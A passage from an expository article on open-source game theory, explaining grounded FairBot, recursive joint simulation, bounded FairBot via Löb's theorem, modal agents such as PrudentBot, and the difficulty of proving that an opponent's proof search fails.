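output the move that my policy chooses after this record
```

All the real programs receive the same sequence. The second line finds the depth T, which is 0 if r0 is below ε. Each number has probability ε of being below ε, so the average depth is (1 − ε)/ε, or 19 at ε = 0.05.

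The loop builds a record of T rounds. For each round, the program removes some numbers from the front of the sequence and runs every player's program on the rest. Suppose ε is 0.05 and the sequence begins 0.62, 0.31, 0.88, 0.02. The first number below 0.05 is r3, so T = 3, and the loop does the following:

| Round | First number in the sequence passed on | Depth of the simulated programs |
|---|---|---|
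| 1 | 0.02 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.31 | 2 |

The programs in round 1 get a number below ε straight away and choose a move with an empty record. Those in round 2 simulate round 1 before choosing, and those in round 3 simulate rounds 1 and 2. The real programs have the moves from all three rounds, and in the last line each applies its policy, a rule that chooses a move for any record.

Every simulation has a smaller depth than the program that started it, and programs at depth 0 simulate nothing, so the process must end. It also ends if the players choose different values of ε, as long as none is zero. Because the record contains every player's move in every round, a policy can follow grim trigger or punish whichever player defected first.

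Each program also has private random numbers that only its real run receives, so a simulation can't reveal what the program will do with them. If a simulated program reads such numbers, the record shows a special symbol in place of its move, and the other programs' policies can punish this as they would a defection. Oesterheld conceded to Filan that players may have legitimate reasons to randomise in private, for instance to choose a password.

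### Storing results instead of repeating them

The program as written halts, but it wastes an enormous amount of work, because every simulated program repeats all the simulations below it. Let C(T) be the number of runs that one program at depth T causes, including its own. A program at depth 0 causes only its own run, so C(0) = 1. With n players, a program at depth T runs n programs at every smaller depth, so

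C(T) = 1 + n[C(0) + C(1) + ... + C(T − 1)].

Without the final term, n × C(T − 1), the right-hand side would equal C(T − 1). So C(T) = (n + 1) × C(T − 1), which gives C(T) = (n + 1)^T. For three players and a depth of 10, this is 4^10, or 1,048,576 runs.

Nearly all of these simulations are duplicates. With n programs and T smaller depths, there are at most n × T different simulations, or 30 in this example. If the computer stores each result the first time and looks it up afterwards (memoisation), it has to run only those 30. If each program took one second, not counting the simulations it runs, running every simulation would take about 12 days. Memoisation would reduce that to about half a minute.

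Cooper and colleagues prove that without memoisation, the average running time is infinite if at least two of the programs have an ε below 1/2, even though every game ends. With three players and ε = 0.05, each depth is 0.95 times as likely as the one before but takes 4 times as many runs, so it adds 3.8 times as much to the average and the total grows without limit.

With memoisation, three players require an average of 3 × 19 = 57 different simulations. Reading the record also takes time. If a policy's running time grows as the k-th power of the record's length, the average total running time grows at most as the (k + 1)-th power of 1/ε. For a policy that reads the record once, k is 1, so halving ε increases the total at most about fourfold. The method is therefore tractable in both the number of players and 1/ε.

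The relevant ε is the smallest one that any player chooses. If one of three players picks 0.001, the simulations can reach an average depth of 999 and number about 3,000, even if the other two picked 0.05. Grounded FairBot doesn't have this weakness with two players, because either program can end the chain.

Memoisation works only if a run always gives the same result for the same input. The shared sequence ensures this, because a simulation's result depends only on which program runs and where its sequence starts. If programs drew fresh random numbers on every run, as the original grounded FairBot does, a stored move would be just one sample of what the program might do. The nested simulations must also share one store, which the software that runs them has to maintain.

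### Simulated rounds as a repeated game

The record a program builds looks like the history of a repeated game in which the real moves come last and are the only ones that earn points. A program can count the simulated rounds before its own move, but it can't determine whether its current run is real or a simulation by another program. Similarly, players in a repeated game that ends with probability ε after each round don't know which round will be the last.

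Cooper and colleagues prove that if all the players, or all but one, submit programs of this kind with the same ε, each player's average payoff is exactly ε times the total they would expect from the repeated game.

Grim trigger shows how this supports cooperation in the two-player Prisoner's Dilemma. A program that starts defecting at some depth gets 3 if that is the real round, which has probability ε given that the game gets that far. If the real round comes later, the other program has seen the defection, so both defect and get 1. The defector's average is 1 + 2ε, or 1.1 at ε = 0.05, compared with 2 for continued cooperation.

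A folk theorem also follows. Any payoffs that the players could reach by coordinating their moves, and that give each player more than their minimax payoff, can be achieved in equilibrium if ε is small enough. Tennenholtz's theorem covers nearly the same payoffs, but its programs had to match character for character, while these programs require players to agree on the shared sequence and on ε. Oesterheld told Filan that if players choose slightly different values of ε, the programs still halt but no longer correspond to repeated games, so their behavior becomes hard to predict.

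### What is lost without shared randomness

If there is no shared sequence, each program can use its own and pass parts of it to the programs it simulates. The programs still halt, and memoisation still keeps the average running time finite. But one program's simulations no longer match another's, or the moves the programs actually make.

Cooper and colleagues illustrate the problem with three pirates who have 30 gold pieces to divide. If all three cooperate, each gets 10. A pirate who defects alone gets 14 and the others get nothing. Each pirate can instead hire a lawyer. One lawyer can't stop a defector, but if two pirates hire lawyers, all three get 9, whatever the third does. The other two can therefore punish a defector only if they both hire lawyers at the same time.

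With a shared sequence, the other two programs simulate the same defection, so both hire lawyers. Full cooperation is then an equilibrium if ε is small enough.

Without a shared random sequence, pirate 1 can submit a program that finds the first number below ε in its sequence and defects if the next number is below 3/4. Removing numbers from the front of a sequence doesn't change which number the program checks, so with any given sequence it defects either at every depth or at none, and simulating more rounds reveals nothing further. Pirates 2 and 3 each see a defection at most 3/4 of the time, independently of each other and of what pirate 1's real program does.

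Suppose they hire lawyers whenever they see one. Both do so at most 9/16 of the time, and pirate 1 then gets 9. The rest of the time, pirate 1 gets 14 after defecting and 10 after cooperating, an average of 13. The overall average is at least

(9/16) × 9 + (7/16) × 13 = 10.75,

which is more than the 10 that pirate 1 gets by cooperating. Defecting in response doesn't help either, because when several pirates defect, the first two in numerical order get 14 each, and pirate 1 is always among them. Cooper and colleagues prove that no other design can fix this if the programs use each other's source code only to run it.

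The loss affects only some games. If each player's payoff is a sum of separate amounts from each player's move, it doesn't matter whether the punishers act at the same moment, and Cooper and colleagues recover a folk theorem without shared randomness. Such games include the two-player Prisoner's Dilemma with Howard's payoffs and the three-player game in which player 1 moves points between the other two. In the three-player game, full cooperation is an equilibrium if ε is below 1/6.

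Extra simulations can sometimes make up for a lack of shared randomness. In one of Cooper and colleagues' examples, player 1 can keep $3 or send it to player 2, who receives double. Player 2 can then keep all $6 or return $4. Suppose player 1's program simulates player 2's program once and sends the money if the simulation returns the $4. Player 2 can submit a program that keeps everything a quarter of the time. It receives the money 75% of the time and then keeps $3 on average, so it averages $2.25 overall, compared with $2 for always returning the $4. If player 1's program runs two independent simulations and requires both to return the $4, player 2's average falls to about $1.69, which is less than it would get by always returning the $4. Player 1's program can safely run several simulations because player 2's program doesn't need to simulate anything.

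Players can also create shared randomness themselves. Each player includes a random string of k bits in their program, and every program combines the strings in the same way to generate one sequence. If each bit of the combined string depends on whether the number of 1s in that position is odd or even, the result is random as long as at least one player chooses bits at random. But k bits can generate only 2^k sequences, so the simulations have a maximum depth. A program that recognised this depth would know that it was not in a simulation and could safely defect. Cooper and colleagues expect a large k to make this impractical, because a program would have to check every possible sequence to find the maximum depth.

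### One device that simulates everyone

Instead of simulating each other separately, the players can let a single device do it. In *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer describe a device that works roughly as follows, with 1% as an example of the stopping probability:

```
with probability 1%: start with an empty record
otherwise: start with the record from another joint simulation
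show the record to all agents and add their moves to it
```

The agents at the deepest level see no record and move first. The agents above them see those moves, and so on up to the real agents, whose moves determine the payoffs. There are 100 levels on average, including the real one, so a game between two agents takes about 200 runs. Each level runs each agent once and passes a single record up, which avoids duplicate runs without memoisation. The agents don't need each other's source code or instructions for simulating each other.

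The simulations have to be nested. If the device ran just one ordinary simulation, agents that saw a result would know that they were real and that the other agent could no longer react to their moves, so both would defect. With nested simulations, an agent that sees a record of any length has only a 1% chance of being real, so it has to consider how the agents above it would react to a defection.

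Kovařík and colleagues prove that this arrangement is equivalent to a repeated game for any number of players, so the same folk theorem follows. The wide range of equilibria includes unfair ones. For example, by threatening grim trigger, one agent could force the other to accept exploitation whenever the number of simulations is divisible by 10. The researchers expect players to use the device only if they all expect to gain, since each would have to agree to delegate the decision to a program.

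### Inputs that the simulator cannot control

All these methods need simulations that a program cannot distinguish from its real run. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* describes a case where this is easy. Alice and Bob each want to give more to a charity if the other does too. They authorise Cecile to donate up to $100,000 for each of them, and each gives her a program that reads a list of numbers and outputs an amount. Cecile runs the nested simulations on her own computer and donates the amounts from the top level. If her computer is secure, the programs cannot distinguish the real run from the simulations.

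If the programs instead had to make the payments through Alice's and Bob's online bank accounts, Cecile would need convincing replicas of the banks' systems. The authors expect the difficulty to rise sharply as an agent has more contact with the outside world.

Random numbers raise the same problem. A simulator can place a program at a smaller depth only if the program takes its random numbers from its input. A program that reads them from a hardware device or an outside service will not use the sequence it receives. Cooper and colleagues show that one player's program can differ considerably from the others and still let them halt. Among other conditions, it must not run itself, it must start only finitely many simulations, and it must pass on the shared sequence with at most a fixed number of entries removed.

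### Opponents that never halt, and time limits

If a program runs forever, any program that simulates it does too. Against such an opponent, grounded FairBot with ε = 0.05 produces no move 95% of the time. Cooper and colleagues leave payoffs undefined when programs don't halt, and consider only program changes after which all the programs still halt.

Real software would need a time limit. *A failed solution to open-source game theory* describes BudgetBot, which simulates its opponent for up to one second and defects if it has no answer by then. Given enough time, BudgetBot would cooperate with grounded FairBot, but their chain of simulations ends only when a run of grounded FairBot acts at once. If one second is enough for 50 such runs, about 8% of chains are still unfinished (0.95^50), and BudgetBot defects even though both programs would have cooperated with more time. Reducing this to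 below one in a thousand would require a limit long enough for 135 runs, nearly seven times the average chain length.

A known limit on depth creates a further problem, which *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* compares to that of repeated games of fixed length. Suppose two agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma and the device never runs more than three simulations. Agents that see three simulated rounds must be real, so they defect. Agents that see two know that any agents above them will defect regardless, so they defect too. The same reasoning leads agents at every lower level to defect, including those that see no simulated rounds.

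When the limit on simulated rounds is high, a program can gain almost nothing by defecting. If two programs follow grim trigger with ε = 0.05 and a limit of 1,000 simulated rounds, defecting early still loses more than it gains. A program could gain only by defecting at the limit, which the game reaches with probability 0.95^1000, or about 5 × 10^−23, so the average gain is at most that fraction of a point. Cooperation is then not strictly an equilibrium, but neither program has a meaningful reason to switch.

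A comment on the forum post suggests giving each program a fixed allowance of computing steps, part of which it can pass on to the programs it runs. This would ensure that every game ends. But if the starting allowance is public and a program can read how much it has left, a program with the full amount can conclude that it is not being simulated, and then defect. The allowance would have to be hidden or random to prevent this.

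## Proving that the other will cooperate

Suppose an opponent's program counts to 10^100 and then cooperates. No computer could finish simulating it, but a short proof can show that the count ends and that the program then cooperates. A program can search for proofs like this one instead of running its opponent. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, studied such a program, bounded FairBot:

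```
search for a proof, at most k characters long, that the other program cooperates with me
if the search finds one: cooperate
otherwise: defect
```

Bounded FairBot searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate, and cooperates only if it finds one within its search budget k. The proof has to follow the rules of a formal system such as Peano Arithmetic, the standard axioms for the natural numbers. If the system proves only true statements, no opponent can exploit bounded FairBot. It defects against a program that always defects, whatever the budget, and cooperates with a program that always cooperates if k is large enough for it to find the short proof. Because the search ends when it reaches the budget, bounded FairBot also makes a move against an opponent that never halts, which a program that simulates its opponent can't do.

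### What two bounded FairBots do

Suppose both players submit bounded FairBot with a budget of 10^100 characters. Each program cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other cooperates. Such a proof would apparently have to show that the other program finds a proof, which would have to show that the first program finds one, and so on. No finite proof could contain the whole chain, so it seems that both searches must fail and both programs must defect.

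Critch reports that he and all of the dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists he had asked got this wrong at first. They either expected the searches to run out or predicted cooperation for an invalid reason, such as that it would be better for both programs. Critch and colleagues later put the question to about 100 graduate students and faculty in computer science. After discussing it in small groups for about five minutes, around 95% still expected defection.

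In fact, if k is large enough, both searches succeed and both programs cooperate.

### Löb's theorem

The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. By giving every statement and every proof a number as its code, logicians can express facts about proofs as facts about numbers. A formal system S that includes arithmetic can therefore express the statement "p has a proof in S", written □p. Löb's theorem is:

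If S proves □p → p, then S proves p.

In words, if S can prove that p would be true if it had a proof, then S can prove p itself.

This is surprising because anyone who trusts S already believes □p → p, that if S proves p, then p is true. Suppose p is the statement 0 = 1. If S could prove "if 0 = 1 has a proof, then 0 = 1", it would also prove 0 = 1. A consistent system therefore can't prove even this much about its own reliability, which is a problem for an agent that wants to prove its successor trustworthy.

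Löb's theorem guarantees that two FairBots cooperate. Let p be the statement that they cooperate with each other, and suppose for now that they can search through proofs of any length. If p has a proof, both programs find it and cooperate, so p is true. S can prove this implication, □p → p, from the programs' source code alone. By Löb's theorem, S then proves p. Critch and colleagues mention a similar story by the logician Raymond Smullyan about a cure that works only if the patient believes in it. Smullyan used Löb's theorem to argue that the cure is bound to work.

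Barasz and colleagues published this argument in 2014 and credited it to Vladimir Slepnev. No computer could run their FairBot, because it must determine whether a statement has a proof of any length, and no program can do that in every case. A real program can only search for proofs up to some limited length, so it can't use a longer one.

### The proof with lengths

Critch therefore proved a version of the theorem that keeps track of lengths. Write □ₙq for "q has a proof of at most n characters". Let p(k) be a statement about a number k, and let f(k) be a length that depends on k. If S proves that

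□_f(k) p(k) → p(k) for every k,

then there is a threshold above which S proves p(k) for every k.

The theorem requires f(k) to grow faster than E(c log k) for every constant c, where E(n) is the number of characters S needs to prove that a given n-character proof exists. Critch expects E(n) to be roughly proportional to n in practical proof systems, because checking a line of a proof mostly means comparing strings. In that case f(k) only has to grow faster than log k. For bounded FairBot, f(k) is the whole budget k, which grows much faster than log k.

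Now let p(k) be the statement that two bounded FairBots with budget k cooperate. The proof uses a length g(k) between log k and k, such as √(k log k). If k is a million, log k is about 20 and g(k) is about 4,500. Leaving out constant factors, the argument goes as follows:

1. Construct a sentence ψ(k) that refers to itself: "If ψ(k) has a proof of at most g(k) characters, then p(k)." A standard result, the diagonal lemma, provides such sentences, much as a quine gives a program access to its own source. The construction has a fixed length, and applying it to a particular k adds about log k characters, the number of binary digits in k.
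2. Suppose that ψ(k) does have a proof of at most g(k) characters. S can confirm this in about E(g(k)) characters, which establishes the "if" part of ψ(k). Together with ψ(k) itself, this gives p(k). The derivation takes about g(k) + E(g(k)) + log k characters. If E(n) is about n, this is roughly 9,000 characters, well within the budget of a million.
3. Both programs would then find a proof of p(k) within their budgets and cooperate. So if ψ(k) has a proof of at most g(k) characters, p(k) is true. But that is exactly what ψ(k) asserts, so S has now proved ψ(k) without assuming it.
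4. This proof covers every sufficiently large k at once, so it has some fixed length N. To obtain the proof for a particular k, S adds a few lines that substitute k into the result, for a total of about 2N + log k characters. If k is large enough, this is less than g(k).
5. So ψ(k) does have a proof of at most g(k) characters, and p(k) follows by step 3.

A single general proof covers every k, and each program only has to apply it to its own k. The length of the complete argument therefore grows only like log k. Doubling the budget of k characters doubles the room for the proof but makes k only one binary digit longer, so the proof fits once k is large enough. This requires a compact notation for numbers. Textbook versions of Peano Arithmetic write 5 as SSSSS0, and in that notation k alone would exceed the budget.

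The proof uses only the fact that the programs cooperate if they find a short enough proof, so it doesn't have to follow the endless chain of each program reasoning about the other. The self-referring sentence still makes the argument hard to grasp intuitively, and Critch and colleagues ask whether a more direct proof exists. *Some constructions for proof-based cooperation without Löb* presents five ways to reach cooperation without Löb's theorem, but they are for agents that can use proofs of any size.

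Critch extended the result to programs that aren't copies of each other. It holds for any two programs that cooperate whenever they find a proof of the other's cooperation, provided that they allow themselves longer proofs for longer opponents. The programs can have different budgets, as long as both are above a threshold, and can be written in different programming languages. For agents without budgets, Barasz and colleagues show that the formal systems can also differ, and even contradict each other, if they share a suitable common core.

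### How large the budget must be

Critch's theorem guarantees that a threshold exists but does not give its value. Duclaux and colleagues proved the result for one specific formal system, replacing Critch's estimate of E(n) with a proven polynomial bound of degree 16. The theorem still holds because k eventually exceeds (log k)^16, but if every constant were 1, this would happen only when k is above about 3 × 10^32. The real threshold may be much lower, since the degree reflects what the researchers could prove, not what the shortest proofs require.

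*Math for AI safety* (2026) lists finding an explicit threshold as an open problem. A polynomial bound with known constants would turn the argument "from a possibility theorem into a budget". The paper suggests starting with a weak formal system and two specific programs, and recording the smallest k at which they cooperate. It also asks whether the threshold grows polynomially with program length, which would determine whether the method remains usable for longer programs.

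### The program that defects against itself

Löb's theorem can also lead to mutual defection. Critch and colleagues describe a mirror image of bounded FairBot, a program that defects only if it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. They call it CUPOD, for "cooperate unless proof of defection". Two copies of CUPOD always defect against each other when k is large, although CUPOD seems nicer than FairBot because it never defects against an opponent that cooperates. If a proof that both copies defect exists and fits the budget, both find it and defect. By Löb's theorem, it follows that such a proof exists for large k.

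A program that searches for a proof makes one move only if it finds a proof and makes the other by default, unlike the programs A and B, which copied each other's moves. When two copies of such a program play each other, both make the move that requires a proof. Critch and colleagues suggest that the same could apply to institutions, which should adopt policies like bounded FairBot's before they open their inner workings to each other. Otherwise, the new transparency could lead each institution to defect because it expects the other to.

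The result also holds with some randomness. In one variant, a program looks for a proof that the opponent cooperates with probability at least q, and if it finds one, it cooperates with probability q. For large k, two copies both cooperate with probability at least 2q − 1, or 80% when q is 0.9. If their random numbers are independent, the probability is q², or 81%.

### The cost of finding the proof

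A short proof can be very hard to find. The alphabetical search that Critch and colleagues analyse takes time exponential in the length of the proof. With a two-symbol alphabet and a shortest proof of 1,000 symbols, the search may have to check about 2 × 10^301 strings. Better search methods help in many cases, but probably no method is fast in every case. Deciding whether a statement has a proof of at most k symbols is NP-hard for systems like Peano Arithmetic.

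Checking a proof takes far less computation than searching for one, because the checking time grows roughly in proportion to the proof's length. If the search tries the right proof first, both programs finish in a tiny fraction of a second. Critch and colleagues note that the theorem still applies, because it doesn't depend on the order in which programs examine the strings.

The right proof depends on how the opponent's program is written, so a programmer can put it first in the search only for opponents they have anticipated. This is a little like the advance agreement that CliqueBot needs, but a mismatch is less serious because bounded FairBot can keep searching, whereas CliqueBot defects as soon as it finds a difference.

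Searching for proofs in a clever order doesn't help when no proof exists. Against a program that always defects, bounded FairBot has to rule out every string up to its budget, and the theorem requires that budget to be large. A program could often avoid the full search by also looking for a proof that the opponent defects and stopping if it finds one.

In their Open Problem 4, Critch and colleagues ask for a practical implementation of bounded FairBot that uses heuristic search in a proof assistant, software for writing proofs that a computer can check. They conjecture that two copies could run, halt and cooperate on an ordinary retail computer, and they ask how much the two programs could differ before this fails.

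Duclaux and colleagues formalized bounded FairBot in Lean 4, a proof assistant, and proved that two copies cooperate. The project took about two months and about 159,000 lines of Lean, most of which AI agents wrote. About 96,000 of those lines establish the degree-16 bound. The researchers did not run the programs' proof searches, which they call computationally impractical, but proved what each program would do. Their Lean proof shows that a suitable proof exists in the programs' own formal system, without writing it out. *Proving Your Way to Cooperation* describes another Lean formalization, with nine programs and hand-written proofs of how each pair plays. Open Problem 4 is harder in one respect, because the programs have to find the proofs themselves while they play.

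### Whether proof or simulation is cheaper

Oesterheld argued in 2018 that simulating an opponent takes less computation than searching for proofs about it. Cooper and colleagues also call simulation more practical. They point out that if the opponent is a large neural network, it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about its output. Critch and colleagues replied that proof can be more efficient if the search prioritizes statements that would end the loop of two programs reasoning about each other.

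Much of the disagreement is about which proof search to compare with simulation. Two grounded FairBots with ε = 0.05 need about 40 runs on average, which is very little computation compared with an alphabetical search for a proof of 1,000 symbols. But if both bounded FairBots try the right proof first, each only has to check that proof, without simulating the other.

The better method also depends on the opponent. A neural network with billions of weights may take a second to run, while a proof about its output might have to account for most of those weights. For the program that counts to 10^100, proof is the only feasible method. Simulation is therefore better for opponents that run quickly but are hard to analyse, and proof is better for opponents that have simple code but run for a long time. Open Problem 4 matters for the cases in between, since nobody has measured how long a good heuristic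 search would take.

### Modal agents

Proof lengths complicate these arguments, so Barasz and colleagues studied modal agents, which can use proofs of any length. A modal agent's move depends only on which statements are provable about how its opponent treats it or certain simpler agents. FairBot with no limit on proof length is a modal agent, since it cooperates with X exactly when □[X cooperates with FairBot] is true.

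CliqueBot is not a modal agent, because it defects against a version of itself with reworded source code. A modal agent responds in the same way to any two opponents that provably behave alike, even if their source code is very different.

Barasz and colleagues wanted an agent that would cooperate with FairBot but defect against CooperateBot, the program that always cooperates. They argued that a player should take the extra point when the other side's cooperation doesn't depend on any prediction. In their example, a person with a cold is deciding whether to stay at home. The virus "cooperates" by not mutating into something worse, but nobody would infect their friends in return.

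An agent that asks only how the opponent treats it can't make this distinction. If it provably cooperates with FairBot, then FairBot provably cooperates with it, and so does CooperateBot. Both opponents therefore give the same answer to its only question. The solution is to ask about a third party. PrudentBot cooperates if it can prove two things:

- The opponent cooperates with PrudentBot.
- The opponent defects against DefectBot, the program that always defects.

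CooperateBot fails the second test, so PrudentBot defects against it. FairBot and another PrudentBot pass both tests. For the second test, PrudentBot uses Peano Arithmetic plus the assumption that Peano Arithmetic is consistent, because it must prove that the opponent's search fails.

Barasz and colleagues also wrote a program that computes what any two modal agents do. It uses a branch of logic called Kripke semantics, and the calculation can proceed in levels numbered from 0. At each level, □p counts as true if p is true at every lower level. Level 0 has no lower levels, so every □p counts as true there.

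When two FairBots play each other, the statement that the other cooperates counts as provable at level 0, so both cooperate. It still counts as provable at level 1 because both cooperated at level 0, and the same happens at every higher level. FairBot also cooperates with DefectBot at level 0, but DefectBot defects at that level, so FairBot defects at level 1 and every level above. An agent's actual move is the one it settles on.

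Barasz and colleagues give no bound on the running time, but one follows from the way the levels work. As the levels rise, □p can change from true to false but never back, because it is false at every level above one where p is false. A calculation with m statements of this kind can therefore have at most m changes. Once a level brings no change, no later level does, so the calculation needs at most about m + 1 levels. The number of pairings to consider, including those with third parties, is at most the number of agents in one definition times the number in the other. The total time is therefore polynomial in the length of the two definitions. Critch and colleagues report that, in practice, the program is fast enough to run tournaments between dozens of modal agents.

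The agents themselves are not tractable, because their searches have no limit. The program predicts their moves from outside and needs their definitions as logical formulas, not as source code. It also doesn't calculate how large a budget a bounded version of each agent would need. Critch and colleagues list that calculation as another open problem.

### Which provers and simulators cooperate

One player may submit a program that searches for proofs while the other submits one that simulates. In his 2022 note, Oesterheld examined four programs: FairBot, PrudentBot, grounded FairBot and CIMCIC. CIMCIC comes from Critch and colleagues and stands for "cooperate if my cooperation implies cooperation from the opponent". It needs to prove only that implication.

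Oesterheld proved that any two of the four programs cooperate, with one condition on PrudentBot, and that each such pair is an equilibrium if ε is small enough. CliqueBot cooperates with none of them.

If it is provable that grounded FairBot cooperates, then FairBot cooperates, by its definition. Grounded FairBot then cooperates too, because it either cooperates at once or copies FairBot's move. So if it is provable that grounded FairBot cooperates, then it does cooperate. By Löb's theorem, it follows that grounded FairBot provably cooperates, and therefore that both agents cooperate.

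CIMCIC doesn't need Löb's theorem to cooperate with grounded FairBot. It only has to prove that grounded FairBot cooperates if CIMCIC does, and this follows directly from grounded FairBot's code.

Pairing a grounded FairBot with a bounded FairBot also shortens the chain of simulations. The grounded FairBot usually simulates its opponent once, and the chain ends there because a bounded FairBot never simulates anything. But that simulation includes a complete proof search, so if the search takes a year, the grounded FairBot usually takes a year too.

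Grounded FairBot sometimes cooperates with DefectBot, 5% of the time if ε = 0.05. The original PrudentBot would therefore defect against it, because it requires its opponent to be certain to defect against DefectBot. Oesterheld's version requires only that the opponent defect against DefectBot with probability at least θ. This PrudentBot and grounded FairBot cooperate with each other if θ is at most 1 − ε, which is 0.95 here. If θ is 0.99, PrudentBot defects and grounded FairBot cooperates only 5% of the time.

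Oesterheld's proofs assume no limit on the length of the proofs that the programs can use. He notes that this matters little for FairBot, since Critch's theorem covers the version with bounded proof length, but more for PrudentBot, which also has to prove that other programs' proof searches fail.

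## Proving that the other's search will fail

Bounded FairBot defects only if its proof search fails, and CUPOD cooperates only if its own search fails. To predict either move, a program that relies on proofs has to prove that the other program's search will fail. Duclaux and colleagues show that this can be harder than proving that a search will succeed, and that the results of several simple matches depend on an unanswered question about proof lengths.

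A successful search produces a proof of at most k symbols that anyone can check. A failed search produces no such evidence, though one can always prove that it failed by showing that each string of up to k symbols is not a proof. The length of that argument grows exponentially with k, and an opponent whose own budget is k needs a proof of failure, or failure certificate, of at most k symbols.

### A failure with no short certificate

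Such a certificate does not always exist. Duclaux and colleagues prove this with a self-defeating program called AntiBot, which plays against a copy of itself:

```
search for a proof, at most k symbols long, that AntiBot defects against AntiBot
if the search finds one: cooperate
otherwise: defect
```

As before, S is the formal system in which the programs search, and it proves only true statements.

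1. Suppose the search succeeds. AntiBot then cooperates, although S has proved that it defects. S would have proved something false, so the search must fail.
2. Because the search fails, AntiBot defects. The statement it was trying to prove is therefore true.
3. Suppose a proof of at most k symbols showed that the search fails and that AntiBot therefore defects. This is exactly the kind of proof AntiBot was looking for, so the search would have succeeded. Any such proof must therefore be longer than k.

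Raising k does not help, because AntiBot's own search then covers longer proofs too. AntiBot works like the earlier program that ran a predictor on its own code and did the opposite of the prediction, except that it uses a proof search instead of a predictor.

### A match that depends on a failed search

AntiBot is an artificial case, but the same difficulty arises when bounded FairBot meets a program that Duclaux and colleagues call CupodTrollBot:

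```
search for a proof, at most k symbols long, that the other program is CUPOD
if the search finds one: defect
otherwise: cooperate
```

Bounded FairBot is not CUPOD, so there is no proof that it is. CupodTrollBot's search for one therefore fails at every budget, and CupodTrollBot cooperates. Bounded FairBot cooperates only if it can prove, in at most k symbols, that CupodTrollBot will cooperate. If such a proof exists, both programs cooperate and get 2 each. If the shortest proof is longer than k symbols, bounded FairBot defects and gets 3, while CupodTrollBot gets 0.

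A short proof can show that bounded FairBot's code differs from CUPOD's, but this isn't enough to show that CupodTrollBot's search will fail. If S were inconsistent, it could also prove that the two are the same, and CupodTrollBot's search might find that proof first. S is in fact consistent, but a proof within S can't assume this and has to establish it as far as it matters here.

The failure of the search and the consistency of S are closely linked:

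- If S has no contradiction of up to slightly more than k symbols, the search fails. A k-symbol proof that the programs are the same, combined with the short proof that they differ, would be such a contradiction.
- If S has a contradiction of slightly fewer than k symbols, the search succeeds. Any statement follows from a contradiction in a few more lines, including the statement that bounded FairBot is CUPOD.

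Bounded FairBot therefore has to prove, in about k symbols, that S has no proof of a contradiction up to about k symbols long. Duclaux and colleagues use the name "bounded consistency problem" for the question of whether such a proof exists. In their precise version, both lengths are within a constant times (log k)² of k, and most of that allowance is for writing out the number k.

The difficulty comes from how CupodTrollBot decides, not from the moves it makes. A program that compared the two texts directly would make the same moves when k is large, but bounded FairBot could work through the comparison and prove that the program cooperates.

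### How long a proof of consistency has to be

Let Con(n) be the statement that no proof in S of n symbols or fewer ends in a contradiction. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies that S cannot prove the single statement that Con(n) holds for all n. But S can prove Con(n) for any particular n, if only by checking every string of n symbols or fewer.

*Incompleteness in the finite domain* (Pudlák, 2016) traces the question of how long a proof of Con(n) must be to the logician Harvey Friedman. In 1979 Friedman proved that the shortest proof has at least n^ε symbols, for some fixed ε > 0 that may be very small. He also asked whether proofs of polynomial length exist, and Pudlák later proved that they do for many systems, including Peano Arithmetic.

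The lower bound uses a sentence much like the one AntiBot tries to prove. Let δ(n) be "this sentence has no proof of n symbols or fewer". By the same reasoning as for AntiBot, δ(n) is true and its shortest proof has more than n symbols. The rest of the argument uses E(n), the number of symbols S needs to prove that a given n-symbol proof exists:

1. If δ(n) did have a proof of n symbols, S could confirm this in E(n) symbols. That would contradict δ(n), so S would have a contradiction of roughly n + E(n) symbols.
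2. S can carry out this reasoning itself, so it can derive δ(n) from Con(n + E(n)) in a few extra lines.
3. Since δ(n) needs more than n symbols, Con(n + E(n)) must need nearly n.

In the handbook chapter *The Lengths of Proofs*, Pudlák shows how the strength of the bound depends on E(n). If E(n) is proportional to n, as Critch expects for practical systems, the shortest proof of Con(n) grows at least in proportion to n. The degree-16 bound that Duclaux and colleagues proved for their own system guarantees only about n^(1/16) symbols, which is 10 symbols when n is 10^16, ignoring constant factors.

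To stay within the polynomial upper bound, S must avoid checking every string. No formula of arithmetic can define truth for all formulas of arithmetic, but a proof of n symbols contains only formulas of limited complexity. For these, S can define truth with a formula of polynomial length. S then proves that the axioms are true and that each rule of logic preserves truth. Every line of a proof with at most n symbols is therefore true, so no line can be 0 = 1.

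Pudlák also found closer bounds for systems with an extra rule for naming an object once it has been proved to exist. In these systems, the shortest proof of Con(n) has at least about n/(log n)² symbols. If the system also has finitely many axioms and is strong enough to encode sequences, the shortest proof has at most a constant times n symbols. For n equal to a million, these bounds are about 2,500 and a million, each times an unknown constant.

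Even these bounds would not determine the outcome of the match with CupodTrollBot. If the constant in the upper bound were 3, bounded FairBot would be guaranteed a proof of at most three million symbols, but it could search only up to one million. The lower bound does not rule out a proof within that limit. The linear upper bound also does not cover Peano Arithmetic, which has infinitely many axioms. Because constant factors matter, the outcome could even depend on how a system counts symbols.

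If bounded FairBot's budget is a sufficiently large polynomial in CupodTrollBot's, the certificate that CupodTrollBot's search fails fits within it, and both programs cooperate. Finding the certificate need not take an exponential search. According to *Reflection principles, propositional proof systems, and theories* (2020), an algorithm can write out proofs of Con(n) in polynomial time for suitable systems. But a larger budget can't solve the problem for two programs that each have to certify that the other's search fails, because only one of them can have the larger budget.

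The certificate may be far longer if the opponent searches in a stronger system, such as S plus an axiom that S is consistent. To show that the opponent's search fails, S may have to prove that this stronger system has no proof of a contradiction up to about k symbols long. The only known general proofs check every string, so their length is exponential in k. Pudlák conjectures that no polynomial-length proofs exist, but expects this to be extremely hard to prove. Proving the conjecture would also establish P ≠ NP, meaning that there are problems whose solutions a computer can check but not always find in polynomial time.

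Even for some stronger systems, short proofs can rule out short contradictions. *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency* (Freund and Pakhomov, 2017) extends Peano Arithmetic with a weakened statement of Peano Arithmetic's consistency that Peano Arithmetic itself cannot prove. The paper shows that Peano Arithmetic has proofs, of length polynomial in n, that the extended system has no proof of a contradiction with n or fewer symbols.

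### PrudentBot with and without a budget

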